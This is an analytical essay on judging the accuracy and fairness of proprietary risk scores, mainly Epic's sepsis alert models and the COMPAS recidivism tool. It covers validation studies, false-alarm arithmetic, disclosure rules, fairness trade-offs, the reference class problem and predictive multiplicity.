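Epic's figure was higher in every comparison, but the difference is negligible for deterioration and deaths in intensive care. Differences in the patients studied can explain some of the larger gaps. Two of the three studies of the end-of-life model included only cancer patients, who resemble one another more than patients in general do, which makes them harder to rank. The third study covered older adults generally and found an AUROC of 0.82, still below Epic's 0.89.

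For the five models with more than one study, results differed between sites far more than chance would explain. A hospital therefore can't rely on either Epic's figure or the average from outside studies. Patel and colleagues recommend that each hospital first run a model and record its scores without showing them to staff.

### How a rare condition produces false alarms

Even a model with a much better AUROC than version 1 can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a model catches 60% of sepsis cases and raises a false alarm for 5% of other patients, which is typical of an AUROC of about 0.9. This is what would happen among 10,000 patients:

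| | Sepsis in 2% of patients | Sepsis in 20% of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 200 | 2,000 |
| Correct alerts | 120 | 1,200 |
| Patients without sepsis | 9,800 | 8,000 |
| False alerts | 490 | 400 |
| Positive predictive value | 20% | 75% |

The model is equally good at ranking patients in both columns. In the first, though, there are 49 patients without sepsis for each one with it, so even a small false-alarm rate produces more false alerts than correct ones. In general,

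$$\text{PPV} = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

where PPV is the positive predictive value, s is the sensitivity, f is the false-alarm rate and π is the share of patients who have the condition. For half the alerts to be right when 2% of patients have sepsis, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 1.2%.

A model with a low positive predictive value can still be useful. An alert that is right 20% of the time picks out patients with ten times the average risk, and a nurse may need only a few minutes to check on each. But staff who see mostly false alerts may start ignoring them, a problem that hospitals call alert fatigue.

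### Version 2 in four health systems

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which combines many small decision trees instead of adding up fixed weights. Hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' data. By August 2025, according to Epic, 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 health care organisations still used version 1.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems. To make the systems comparable, they set each system's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

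| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Stays with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False-alarm rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Version 2 was better than version 1 in all four systems. This time, the AUROCs Epic had reported, 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites, were within the range that outside tests found. However, Wong and colleagues had to cite a video meeting with Epic's staff for those figures, so readers can't look them up.

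The model had its best AUROC at MetroHealth, but its positive predictive value was lower there than at Oregon because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. Its AUROC was lower at Michigan and Oregon, large referral hospitals where more patients develop sepsis after admission. The thresholds also varied, so each hospital has to set its own, as with Google's system in London.

The 60% sensitivity also excludes some patients. Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, so the researchers excluded anyone who developed sepsis in that time. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If those cases were counted as missed, the model's sensitivity there would be 42%.

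All four systems had retrained the model before switching it on, so each used a slightly different one. A fifth hospital that retrains version 2 will have a model that nobody has tested. These results are good evidence for claim A, about models of this kind, but the fifth hospital still has to check claim B for itself.

### Scoring by patient or by prediction

The model scores a patient about 480 times during a five-day hospital stay. Suppose it raises a false alert on each of the first four days and a fifth alert a few hours before she develops sepsis. Researchers who count patients would record a success, because the model flagged her before the sepsis began, but those who count alerts would find that only one in five was correct.

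Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, scored version 2 of Epic's model by patient and by prediction on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. The model's AUROC was 0.86 when scored by patient and 0.62 when scored by prediction. The number of false alerts for each true one was six by patient and 24 by prediction.

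To evaluate the model at the patient level, the researchers used each sepsis patient's highest score in the eight hours before onset and every other patient's highest score from the whole stay. This makes the model look better because it ignores earlier false alerts about patients who later developed sepsis. It also looks better because the other patients typically stayed for less than five hours, compared with almost seven days for those with sepsis, so they had little time to set off a false alert.

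Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to interrupt staff less. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUROC fell to 0.53. Patients who develop sepsis often set off a false alert early on, and muting can hide the correct alert that follows.

The Boston result is probably towards the pessimistic end. In the four-system test, scoring by prediction gave an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours, but those systems had retrained the model, unlike the Boston hospitals. The Boston team also calculated the AUROC separately for each hour after admission and averaged the results. High scores and sepsis are both most common soon after patients arrive, so an AUROC calculated over all hours together may be higher partly because the model gives new arrivals higher scores.

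The appropriate way to score depends on how the alerts are used. A hospital choosing patients for a watch list can reasonably count patients, but a nurse who must answer every alert needs to know how often an alert is right. Even with per-prediction scoring, the four-system study found that staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis in the next 12 hours.

### Predictions made before staff suspect sepsis

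A sepsis alert is most useful if it comes before staff realise something is wrong. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested whether version 1 could do this, using 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan. They treated the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test for assessing sepsis) as a sign that staff suspected sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria.

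| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUROC of 0.47 is slightly worse than chance. About 5% of all the patients developed sepsis, so an alert at this stage gave no useful information about a patient's risk.

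Version 1 used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. If a doctor recognised 80 of 100 sepsis cases, a program that raised an alert whenever she ordered antibiotics for suspected sepsis would also flag 80. It would match her in a comparison of totals, but it would find no cases without her. A claim that a model recognises sepsis better than people must therefore be based on predictions made before people have acted.

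The fall to 0.47 comes only partly from copying doctors. Earlier predictions are also harder because the record contains less information. Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored doctors' orders, and its AUROC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51. Version 1 fell further, which suggests that it depended more on what doctors had done.

Version 2 does much better on this test. In the four-system study, its AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when only predictions before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order counted, and its correct predictions typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, evaluated a retrained version 2 on 198,494 encounters in and around Boston while staff couldn't see its scores. Excluding predictions made after antibiotic or culture orders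 hardly changed the results. Excluding those made after a lactate order lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75 on the sepsis definition used to train the model, which is still well above chance.

These results make it likely that version 2 detects some sepsis before staff act on it. It is less clear whether it does so before they suspect sepsis, since a doctor can worry about a patient for some time before ordering anything. The official start of sepsis is an even poorer guide to when a doctor would act. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patient met the definition that Epic used to train version 2. An alert three hours before that point could therefore come four hours after a doctor would have acted.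 But clinicians reading a case description may notice more than they would on a busy ward.

The outcome used to judge the model also depends on doctors' decisions. The four-system study counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics. As with radiologists' labels, the model would be marked wrong for catching a case that staff missed. An alert could also prompt a doctor to order both, which could help the patient meet the study's definition. Wong and colleagues think this had little effect because sepsis rates didn't change when the hospitals switched to version 2, though they were already using alerts from version 1.

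The alert's AUROC also depends on the definition of sepsis. On the same Boston encounters, Dutta and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.94, 0.89 and 0.85 under three standard definitions.

None of these studies asked clinicians to predict sepsis for the same patients at the same moments as the model. Ostermayer and colleagues point out that showing a model is superior requires comparing it with clinicians working unaided. So the evidence shows that version 2 can rank patients by risk, but not that it ranks them better than a doctor or nurse would.

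A model could still help patients without outperforming people, for instance by prompting a busy doctor to act on a vague worry. When Kamran and colleagues published their results, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had reported better patient outcomes with the same model (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*). In one such study, the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after a hospital introduced the alert.

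Dutta and colleagues consider that study prone to bias, because it identified sepsis from billing codes and the hospital may have begun to record milder cases. If 20 of 100 patients recorded as having sepsis die, and the hospital starts to record 50 mild cases who all survive, the death rate falls from 20% to 13% even though the alert saved no one. Randomly assigning patients to care with or without the alert, as the Swedish screening trial did with AI, would avoid this problem.

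### The US disclosure rule and who can read the disclosures

Epic keeps the documentation for its models on a website that requires a login from a customer institution. Doctors and researchers at those institutions can read how Epic developed version 2, but patients and journalists can't.

HTI-1, a rule from the federal office that certifies medical-record software (ONC, 2024), requires developers who supply a predictive tool as part of certified software to provide a "model card" describing how they developed, trained and validated it. The rule was meant to help health care organisations and their staff. Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule* reports that the government wanted clinical users to be able to judge whether an algorithm was fair, valid, effective and safe.

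On 28 October 2026 ONC published another rule, HTI-5, which will remove the model-card requirements and the related duties to manage the risks of predictive tools when it takes effect on 28 December 2026 (Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course*, 2026). When ONC proposed the change, it argued that nobody had demonstrated the cards' clinical usefulness (Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*). The American Hospital Association, whose members buy these tools, asked ONC to keep the requirement (TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*).

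A model card would have been of limited help with version 1. Hospitals could already read Epic's AUROC, but the figure didn't hold for their patients. If a card had included Epic's definition of sepsis, though, hospitals could have anticipated this and known what to check in their own tests.

After December, hospitals can still demand such information in their contracts. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* notes that FDA requirements and anti-discrimination law will continue to apply to some tools. Patients have no contract with Epic, so they depend on hospitals to test the model and publish the results. They generally can't repeat the analysis, because it uses confidential medical records. Tuttle and colleagues, for example, could not release their data.

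## COMPAS: whether a secret risk score beats human judgement

COMPAS is a score that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. Journalists and researchers can't see its formula, but they can count its errors without its maker's help because arrest records, unlike medical records, are often public.

COMPAS, made by Northpointe (now Equivant), uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to rate three risks from 1 to 10: misconduct before trial, any new crime and a new violent crime. Northpointe treats the calculation as a trade secret. Its guide for practitioners describes the violence score as a weighted sum of five variables, including age, but doesn't give the weights, as *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) notes. Outsiders disagree on how much information COMPAS uses. Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than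 Web Survey Takers* (2018) gives the number of variables as 137, while Science News' *Are computers better than people at predicting who will commit another crime?* gives it as six.

### The Loomis ruling

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to trying to flee a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. His COMPAS report rated him high on all three risks. The judge cited the report as one of the reasons for refusing probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by supervision. Loomis appealed, partly because he couldn't challenge the score's accuracy when its maker wouldn't reveal how it worked.

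The Wisconsin Supreme Court unanimously rejected Loomis's appeal in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that he could check the 21 answers about his record listed in the report, such as his number of arrests, and could argue that other facts showed the score was wrong. The trial judge had also said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, according to Wikipedia's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

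Checking the answers is of limited use to a defendant who can't see how they are weighted. If a report lists 12 arrests and the true number is 10, he can correct the mistake, but he can't tell whether his score should fall from 8 to 6 or stay at 8. The judges also ruled without finding out whether COMPAS treats being male as a risk factor or only compares men with other men, which Loomis and the state disagreed about.

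The court barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and from treating it as the deciding factor in whether that person can live safely under supervision. Any report containing a COMPAS score must also carry warnings, including that the weights are secret, that the score identifies high-risk groups rather than high-risk individuals, and that nobody had yet validated COMPAS on people in Wisconsin. COMPAS's developer had said he didn't design it for sentencing, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016).

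Evidence from other states was mixed. A 2007 report for California's prison department found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners. A 2010 study for the same department found that the score for general reoffending met the conventional standard but the violence score didn't. The Wisconsin Supreme Court said it could not judge this research, so the state's judges received a list of warnings but no error rate for Wisconsin.

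The public could measure COMPAS's accuracy without its formula, but they would need the scores of many defendants and a record of what those people did next.

### Untrained people against COMPAS

Julia Dressel, then a student at Dartmouth, noticed that people arguing about COMPAS assumed it predicted better than humans, but she couldn't find any research proving it (Route Fifty, *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People*, 2018). She and her supervisor tested the assumption using data on 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida, whose scores and later arrests the news organisation ProPublica had published (Dressel and Farid, *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, 2018).

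Dressel and Farid recruited 400 people online and showed each one short descriptions of 50 defendants, including age, sex, current charge and criminal record. The participants predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years, and after every answer they learned whether they were right. Twenty people judged each defendant.

On average, individuals were right 62% of the time. The pooled answers of each group of 20 were right 67% of the time, and COMPAS was right 65.2% of the time. With 1,000 defendants, the gap between the groups and COMPAS could easily be chance, since its 95% interval runs from about two points in COMPAS's favour to five in the groups' favour. A formula that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions was as accurate as COMPAS.

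The crowd and COMPAS were about equally accurate, but they agreed on only 69.2% of the defendants and gave opposite predictions for the rest. Their accuracies imply that both were wrong on 18.5% of the defendants, while only the crowd was right on 16% and only COMPAS was right on 14.5%.

Whether COMPAS beat people here depends on the human baseline. *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* argues that COMPAS was more accurate than individuals and as good as a group of 20. A judge normally decides alone, so individuals are arguably the fairer comparison, though these individuals had no legal training.

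People and COMPAS also made different errors. *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (2018) found that people correctly identified more of the defendants who reoffended, while COMPAS correctly identified more of those who didn't. But people also gave higher scores, averaging 5.1 out of 10 against COMPAS's 4.6. Anyone who predicts reoffending more readily will identify more reoffenders and wrongly flag more of the other defendants, so this pattern doesn't show that people are better at telling who will reoffend.

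### Why the answer depended on the test

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, suspected that Dressel and Farid's experiment had made the task unusually easy for people. They repeated it with 645 participants and four sets of defendants, and randomly chose which participants learned the outcome after each prediction. Two of the sets came from Broward County:

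| Prediction | Defendants who did it | People, no feedback | People, with feedback | COMPAS | Always answering "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest for any new crime | 48% | 62% | 64% | 65% | 52% |
| Arrest for a new violent crime | 11% | 60% | 83% | 89% | 89% |

(The last four columns give the share of correct answers. The results with feedback use only each person's final ten answers.)

The first row reproduces Dressel and Farid's result. In the second, people did much worse than COMPAS, especially without feedback, because they predicted far too much violence. Suppose someone predicts that 40 of 100 defendants will reoffend. At least 29 of those predictions are wrong if only 11 defendants do, but all 40 could be right if 48 do, as in the first row. Overestimating risk therefore reduces accuracy much less when about half of defendants reoffend than when few do.

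Participants predicted violent crime too often, even though the researchers repeatedly told them how rare it was. Feedback mostly corrected this, since someone who keeps wrongly predicting violence learns to predict it less. Judges get little such feedback, because they learn what happened to a defendant much later, if ever.

COMPAS's 89% accuracy isn't impressive either, because a program that answered "no" every time would match it. Lin and colleagues therefore also compared how well people and algorithms ranked defendants by risk, using data from two other states and a different risk tool, the LSI-R.

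In one of those states, 9% of the people in the data returned to prison. Participants who read descriptions with 15 risk factors placed 58% of the eventual reoffenders in the riskier half of their rankings, compared with 50% for guessing. The LSI-R placed 74% there, and the researchers' simple statistical model placed 80%. When the descriptions contained only five factors, people ranked defendants about as well as the tools did. The extra facts, such as employment and drug use, helped the researchers' model but not the people.

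This is fairly good evidence that algorithms predict better than untrained people in conditions like those of a court, where files are long, feedback is rare and most defendants don't commit serious new crimes. The dispute isn't entirely over, since Scientific American reports that researchers from the earlier study contested the results. None of this evidence concerns judges, who have experience and see the defendant in person, and testing them requires data on their real decisions.

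### Errors that nobody can see

When a judge jails a defendant before trial, nobody finds out what the defendant would have done if released. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, because the judge's decisions determine which cases have a known outcome. A screening service can follow up the women it doesn't recall, but follow-up can't supply the missing outcomes for jailed defendants.

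Not knowing whether jailed defendants would have reoffended can make an algorithm look better than it is. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records and 50 of them make threats in the courtroom. The judge jails those 50 and releases the others, of whom five reoffend. An algorithm that uses only the records will estimate a 10% reoffending rate from the released defendants and recommend releasing all 100. If 30 of the jailed defendants would have reoffended, the true rate for the whole group is 35%. Testing the algorithm on released defendants can't expose the mistake, because their rate is 10%.

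Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) found a partial way round this in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, using about 750,000 New York City defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. Some of the city's judges release many more people than others. If judges receive similar mixes of cases, researchers can start with the people whom a lenient judge released and let an algorithm choose which of them to jail as well, until it has jailed as many as a strict judge. These invented figures for 100 defendants per judge show the method:

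| Who decides | Jailed | Released | Released and missed court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 10 | 90 | 18 |
| Strict judge | 20 | 80 | 14 |
| Lenient judge, then the algorithm | 20 | 80 | 11 |

The algorithm would jail ten of the 90 defendants the lenient judge released. Seven of those ten had missed court, so jailing them would leave 11 who missed court among the other 80. These outcomes are known because the lenient judge released all 90. The strict judge jailed just as many people but prevented fewer missed appearances.

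The comparison is fair only under certain assumptions:

- Courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. Otherwise the strict judge may simply have had riskier defendants.
- Lenient judges are no better than strict ones at noticing risks that aren't in the record. If they are better, the algorithm gets credit for their skill.
- Missed court appearances are the right thing to count. New York law told judges to consider only the risk of flight, but they may have thought about violence too, or about a defendant's children. A judge who jailed a dangerous man who would have turned up for trial would look mistaken.

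Kleinberg and colleagues also estimated that if the algorithm made every decision, missed appearances could fall by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the number in jail could fall by up to 41.9% with no more missed appearances. These estimates are less certain than the comparison between judges, because the algorithm would release some people whom judges had jailed. The researchers had to assume that those people would behave like released defendants with similar records. They still found a gain when they made that assumption more pessimistic.

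One of their findings does not depend on such an assumption. Judges released almost half of the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest, and 56% of those released missed court. It is hard to believe that judges meant to take that risk, so an algorithm could probably improve on New York's judges. But the researchers built this algorithm themselves and tested it on past bail decisions. Their result supports claim A, about what such algorithms can do, but provides little evidence about how well COMPAS works at a sentencing hearing in Wisconsin.

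### Why one score can't be equally fair by every measure

ProPublica collected the Broward County data for its investigation *Machine Bias* (2016), which found that COMPAS predicted reoffending correctly 61% of the time, compared with the 68% that Northpointe claimed. It also found that the errors differed by race. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had given a medium or high score to about 45% of the black defendants and 23% of the white ones.

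Northpointe replied that black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend, so a score meant the same thing for both groups. ProPublica and Northpointe could both be right because the two groups reoffended at different rates. In Dressel and Farid's sample, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Court software no better than Mechanical Turk at predicting repeat crime*. The next table uses similar rates for two imaginary groups of 1,000 people and a score with two levels.

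| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| Rated high risk | 500, of whom 350 reoffend (70%) | 250, of whom 175 reoffend (70%) |
| Rated low risk | 500, of whom 150 reoffend (30%) | 750, of whom 225 reoffend (30%) |
| Non-reoffenders rated high risk | 150 of 500 (30%) | 75 of 600 (12.5%) |
| Reoffenders rated low risk | 150 of 500 (30%) | 225 of 400 (56%) |

The score is perfectly calibrated because "high risk" means a 70% chance of reoffending in both groups. Yet among people who would never reoffend, those in group 1 are more than twice as likely to be rated high risk as those in group 2.

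Rearranging the formula for the positive predictive value of a sepsis alert shows that this isn't a quirk of the numbers:

$$f = s \cdot \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}$$

Here f is the share of non-reoffenders rated high risk, s is the share of reoffenders rated high risk, π is the share of the group who reoffend, and PPV is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend. If two groups have the same PPV and the same s but different values of π, they must have different values of f, unless the score never raises a false alarm. For example, if PPV and s are both 70%, and 50% of group 1 and 40% of group 2 reoffend, f is 30% in group 1 and 20% in group 2. A court could equalise f by setting a different threshold for each group, but a high rating would then mean a different risk in each group.

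*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes a related objection from critics of ProPublica's comparison, that false positive rates mean little without accounting for how common reoffending is in each group. But the data record arrests, not crimes. If police are quicker to arrest black people for the same behaviour, part of the gap in recorded reoffending comes from policing, and a score that predicts arrests accurately will reproduce it. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* suggests that COMPAS may reflect bias in the justice system even if the algorithm adds none.

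Going back to human judgement wouldn't remove the disparity. According to Pacific Standard's *Does Big Data Belong in Courtrooms?*, Dressel and Farid's participants wrongly predicted reoffending for close to 40% of black defendants and under 30% of white ones, much as COMPAS did. Telling participants a defendant's race hardly changed their predictions.

The public can't check "more reliable than a judge" as a single claim, because a score could make fewer errors overall and still wrongly label more people in one group as dangerous. Outsiders can measure each kind of error if they have the data, but they also need to decide how much each one matters. *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms* (2025) shows this by combining measures of COMPAS's accuracy and fairness into one overall rating, which depends on the weight given to each.

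That paper, like much of the research on COMPAS, relies on data ProPublica published in 2016. The data made independent checks possible, but they come only from Broward County, Florida, and are more than a decade old. The court in Loomis warned that risk tools need constant monitoring because populations change, so a judge who receives a COMPAS score today can't assume that the Broward error rates still apply.

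### What people can demand when a score counts against them

Loomis could see his score and the answers it was based on, but not how it was calculated. European law now entitles some people to more information. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered the case of a woman whom a mobile operator had refused a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet sent her information suggesting that her credit was very good.

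The CJEU ruled that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied. A complicated formula wouldn't be enough, because she has to be able to understand the explanation. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. A defendant whose COMPAS report lists two arrests too many would learn from such an explanation how much the error changed his score.

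A company can't withhold the information simply by calling it a trade secret. It must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. In Loomis's case, by contrast, the courts ruled without knowing the weights COMPAS used.

An explanation still doesn't establish that a score is accurate. A company could explain clearly that it marks down everyone under 25 without giving any evidence that young people default more often. Checking accuracy requires other people's scores and records of whether they later defaulted. An expert appointed by the Vienna court asked for other people's scores from the six months before and after the woman's, to check that the company had described its method truthfully. The requested list would not have shown who later failed to pay.

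The ruling also covers only decisions that a computer makes on its own. In an earlier judgment, the CJEU interpreted this broadly and counted a credit score as a decision if a lender or other company "draws strongly" on it, according to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. Even so, a European defendant in Loomis's position probably couldn't rely on the ruling. A judge who weighs a score alongside other evidence makes the decision himself, and a separate EU law governs how police and prosecutors handle personal data.

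The EU's AI Act will eventually cover such tools. It classes many systems used in law enforcement and the administration of justice as high-risk, and will require their makers to state each system's accuracy in its instructions for use. Those instructions go to the authority that uses the system, so a defendant may still have to ask for them. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them for these systems until 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

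According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the rules apply to a system already in use by that date only if its maker significantly changes the design afterwards. Public authorities' systems must comply by the end of 2030 even if their design doesn't change, according to Soares's *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (2026). Until then, a European court or police force could keep using an older risk score without its maker having to meet the Act's accuracy requirements.

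## What a score can say about one person

Even a defendant who could see a risk tool's formula and error rates could learn little from his own case about whether his score was right. Suppose the tool gives him a 30% chance of reoffending within two years. Both reoffending and not reoffending are consistent with that score. If he does reoffend, that is only weak evidence that the score was too low, because reoffending is only twice as likely with a risk of 60% as with a risk of 30%.

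The outcomes of many people are much better evidence. If 1,000 people get a score of 30% and 300 of them reoffend, the tool is calibrated at that level. But about 300 would also reoffend if half of the 1,000 had a 10% risk and the other half had a 50% risk. The total doesn't show which half the defendant is in.

### The reference class problem

The natural next step is to look at people who resemble him more closely. Suppose he is under 25, has a job and has a child. These are invented outcomes for the 1,000 people with his score:

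| Group | People | Reoffended | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with a score of 30% | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| Under 25 | 400 | 160 | 40% |
| Has a job | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| Under 25 with a job | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Under 25 with a job and a child | 20 | 2 | 10% |

All five rates are correct, and he belongs to all five groups, but the data don't determine which rate is his. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Choosing the narrowest group doesn't help much, because two out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 32%, and narrowing the group by a few more facts would leave him as its only member.

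Doctors face the same problem. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010) points out that valid methods can give the same patient very different risks when they use different risk factors. Calibration by group doesn't solve this. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) argues that belonging to a group doesn't by itself make a fact about the group relevant to a person's own probability.

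What would it mean for the defendant's own risk to be 30%? The statistician Philip Dawid compares the main answers in *On Individual Risk* (2014):

| View of probability | What "30%" means | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | In a very long series of people like him, 30% reoffend | They would have to match him in every relevant respect |
| Personal | Someone with certain information would bet on it at those odds | Someone else may have different information or opinions |
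| Propensity | He has a tendency of that strength | Nobody knows how to measure it except through group frequencies |
| Logical | The evidence supports reoffending to that degree | There is no routine way to calculate the degree |

(The probability most people learn at school, which counts equally likely outcomes, works for dice and cards but not for defendants.)

Some risk tools also print a range, such as 20% to 32%. It can describe uncertainty about a group's rate, but some psychologists have claimed that the range for an individual is far wider. Their example was a card game in which the player wins unless the card is a diamond. They calculated that the chance of winning a single deal lies between 12% and 99%. Dawid rejects this range because the chance is 75%, and the player either wins or loses the deal.

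Dawid then works in the opposite direction, starting with forecasts for individuals and asking what outcomes would discredit them. Suppose it rains only on odd-numbered days and a forecaster always gives a 50% chance of rain. The forecasts are calibrated overall, but not on the odd-numbered days alone, when it always rains. A stricter test checks the forecasts on every subset of days that somebody could pick using the forecaster's own information. Two forecasters who use the same information and both pass all such tests must, in the long run, give almost the same forecasts.

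This is probably as close as anyone can get to a correct individual risk, but it has serious limits. The agreement holds only in the long run, so a change to one person's forecast would never be detectable. No method can guarantee forecasts that pass the tests. The right number also depends on the information available, so a probation officer who knows that the defendant has just moved away from his old friends might properly put his risk at 15% when the tool puts it at 30%. Dawid concludes that objective individual risks don't exist. He suggests placing limited confidence in forecasts from someone whose earlier forecasts have passed a good range of tests.

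### Equally accurate models that disagree

What a score can say about one person depends on the choice of model as well as the choice of group. Suppose two models each get 30 of 100 people wrong. They could be wrong about the same 30 and always agree, or they could have no errors in common and give opposite answers for 60 of the 100. Comparing their accuracy wouldn't reveal the difference. Researchers call this kind of disagreement between equally accurate models predictive multiplicity.

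In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019) measured how often models with similar accuracy disagree about the same person. They used the Broward County data behind the COMPAS debate, but trained new models instead of testing COMPAS itself. The best model that used a weighted sum made the wrong prediction for about a third of people. They then searched for all models of that type with an error rate at most one percentage point higher. For 44% of people, at least one of these models disagreed with the best model's prediction. Replacing the best model with the most different one would have changed 17% of predictions.

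Across eight datasets on reoffending and missed court dates, the share of people with conflicting predictions ranged from 4% to 53%. The share also differed by race. In the Broward data on violent crime, it was 73% for black defendants and 37% for white defendants.

More recent studies find conflict too, though the amount depends on the task and on which models the researchers compare:

- Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, used decision trees on the COMPAS data. With 500 trees, 48% of people had at least one conflicting prediction. With a complete set of more than 2 million, the figure was 52%.
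- Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, built 78 similarly accurate models for prisons in Catalonia. All 78 agreed about nearly 70% of the prisoners released in 2019, and two models picked at random agreed about 91%. The models also had to treat groups similarly and to lower the score when a prisoner made progress, which may have made them more alike.
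- Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 50 copies of each of several medical-image models. The copies differed only in the random numbers that set the starting values of their last layer. They gave conflicting diagnoses for 1.2% of images in the best case, which involved blood cells, and for 50% in the worst, a test of 156 breast ultrasounds.

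Risk scores conflict when nearly equally good models give the same person widely different scores. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) proposes reporting the lowest and highest risks that such models give each person. A defendant with a score of 30% could then learn whether his scores from the other models range from 28% to 33% or from 10% to 60%.

#### What disagreement and agreement show

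If equally accurate models disagree about a person, their accuracy gives no reason to prefer one answer. The person's result may depend on a developer's arbitrary choice, even a random number. That is a good reason to ask for a human review, but it doesn't show that the result is wrong. Frohnapfel and colleagues propose that makers of high-risk systems give their customers a tool that calculates the share of models that give the minority answer for each person. They argue that this would help makers meet the EU AI Act's requirement to report accuracy for "specific persons", but the Act doesn't mention such a measure.

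Agreement between models is much weaker evidence, partly because models can share mistakes. Lockfisch and colleagues found chest X-rays that all 50 copies misread. The Catalan figures suggest shared mistakes are common among those models too. The models that Singh and Castillo started from were wrong about 35% of prisoners. If the 78 models were wrong about as often, two that disagree about only 9% of prisoners must both be wrong about roughly 30%.

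Agreement can also mean that nobody tried sufficiently different models. When Marx and colleagues trained 1,100 models by varying two standard settings, they found conflicts for only 10% of people instead of 44%. Frohnapfel and colleagues created artificial data in which half of the cases had outcomes as random as a coin toss. Models trained on one fixed sample often agreed about those cases because they had all learned the same chance patterns in it. Training each model on a different random selection from the sample revealed most of the missing conflict, even with only 200 models. An outsider who finds no conflict therefore can't rule one out, although finding one would prove that it exists.

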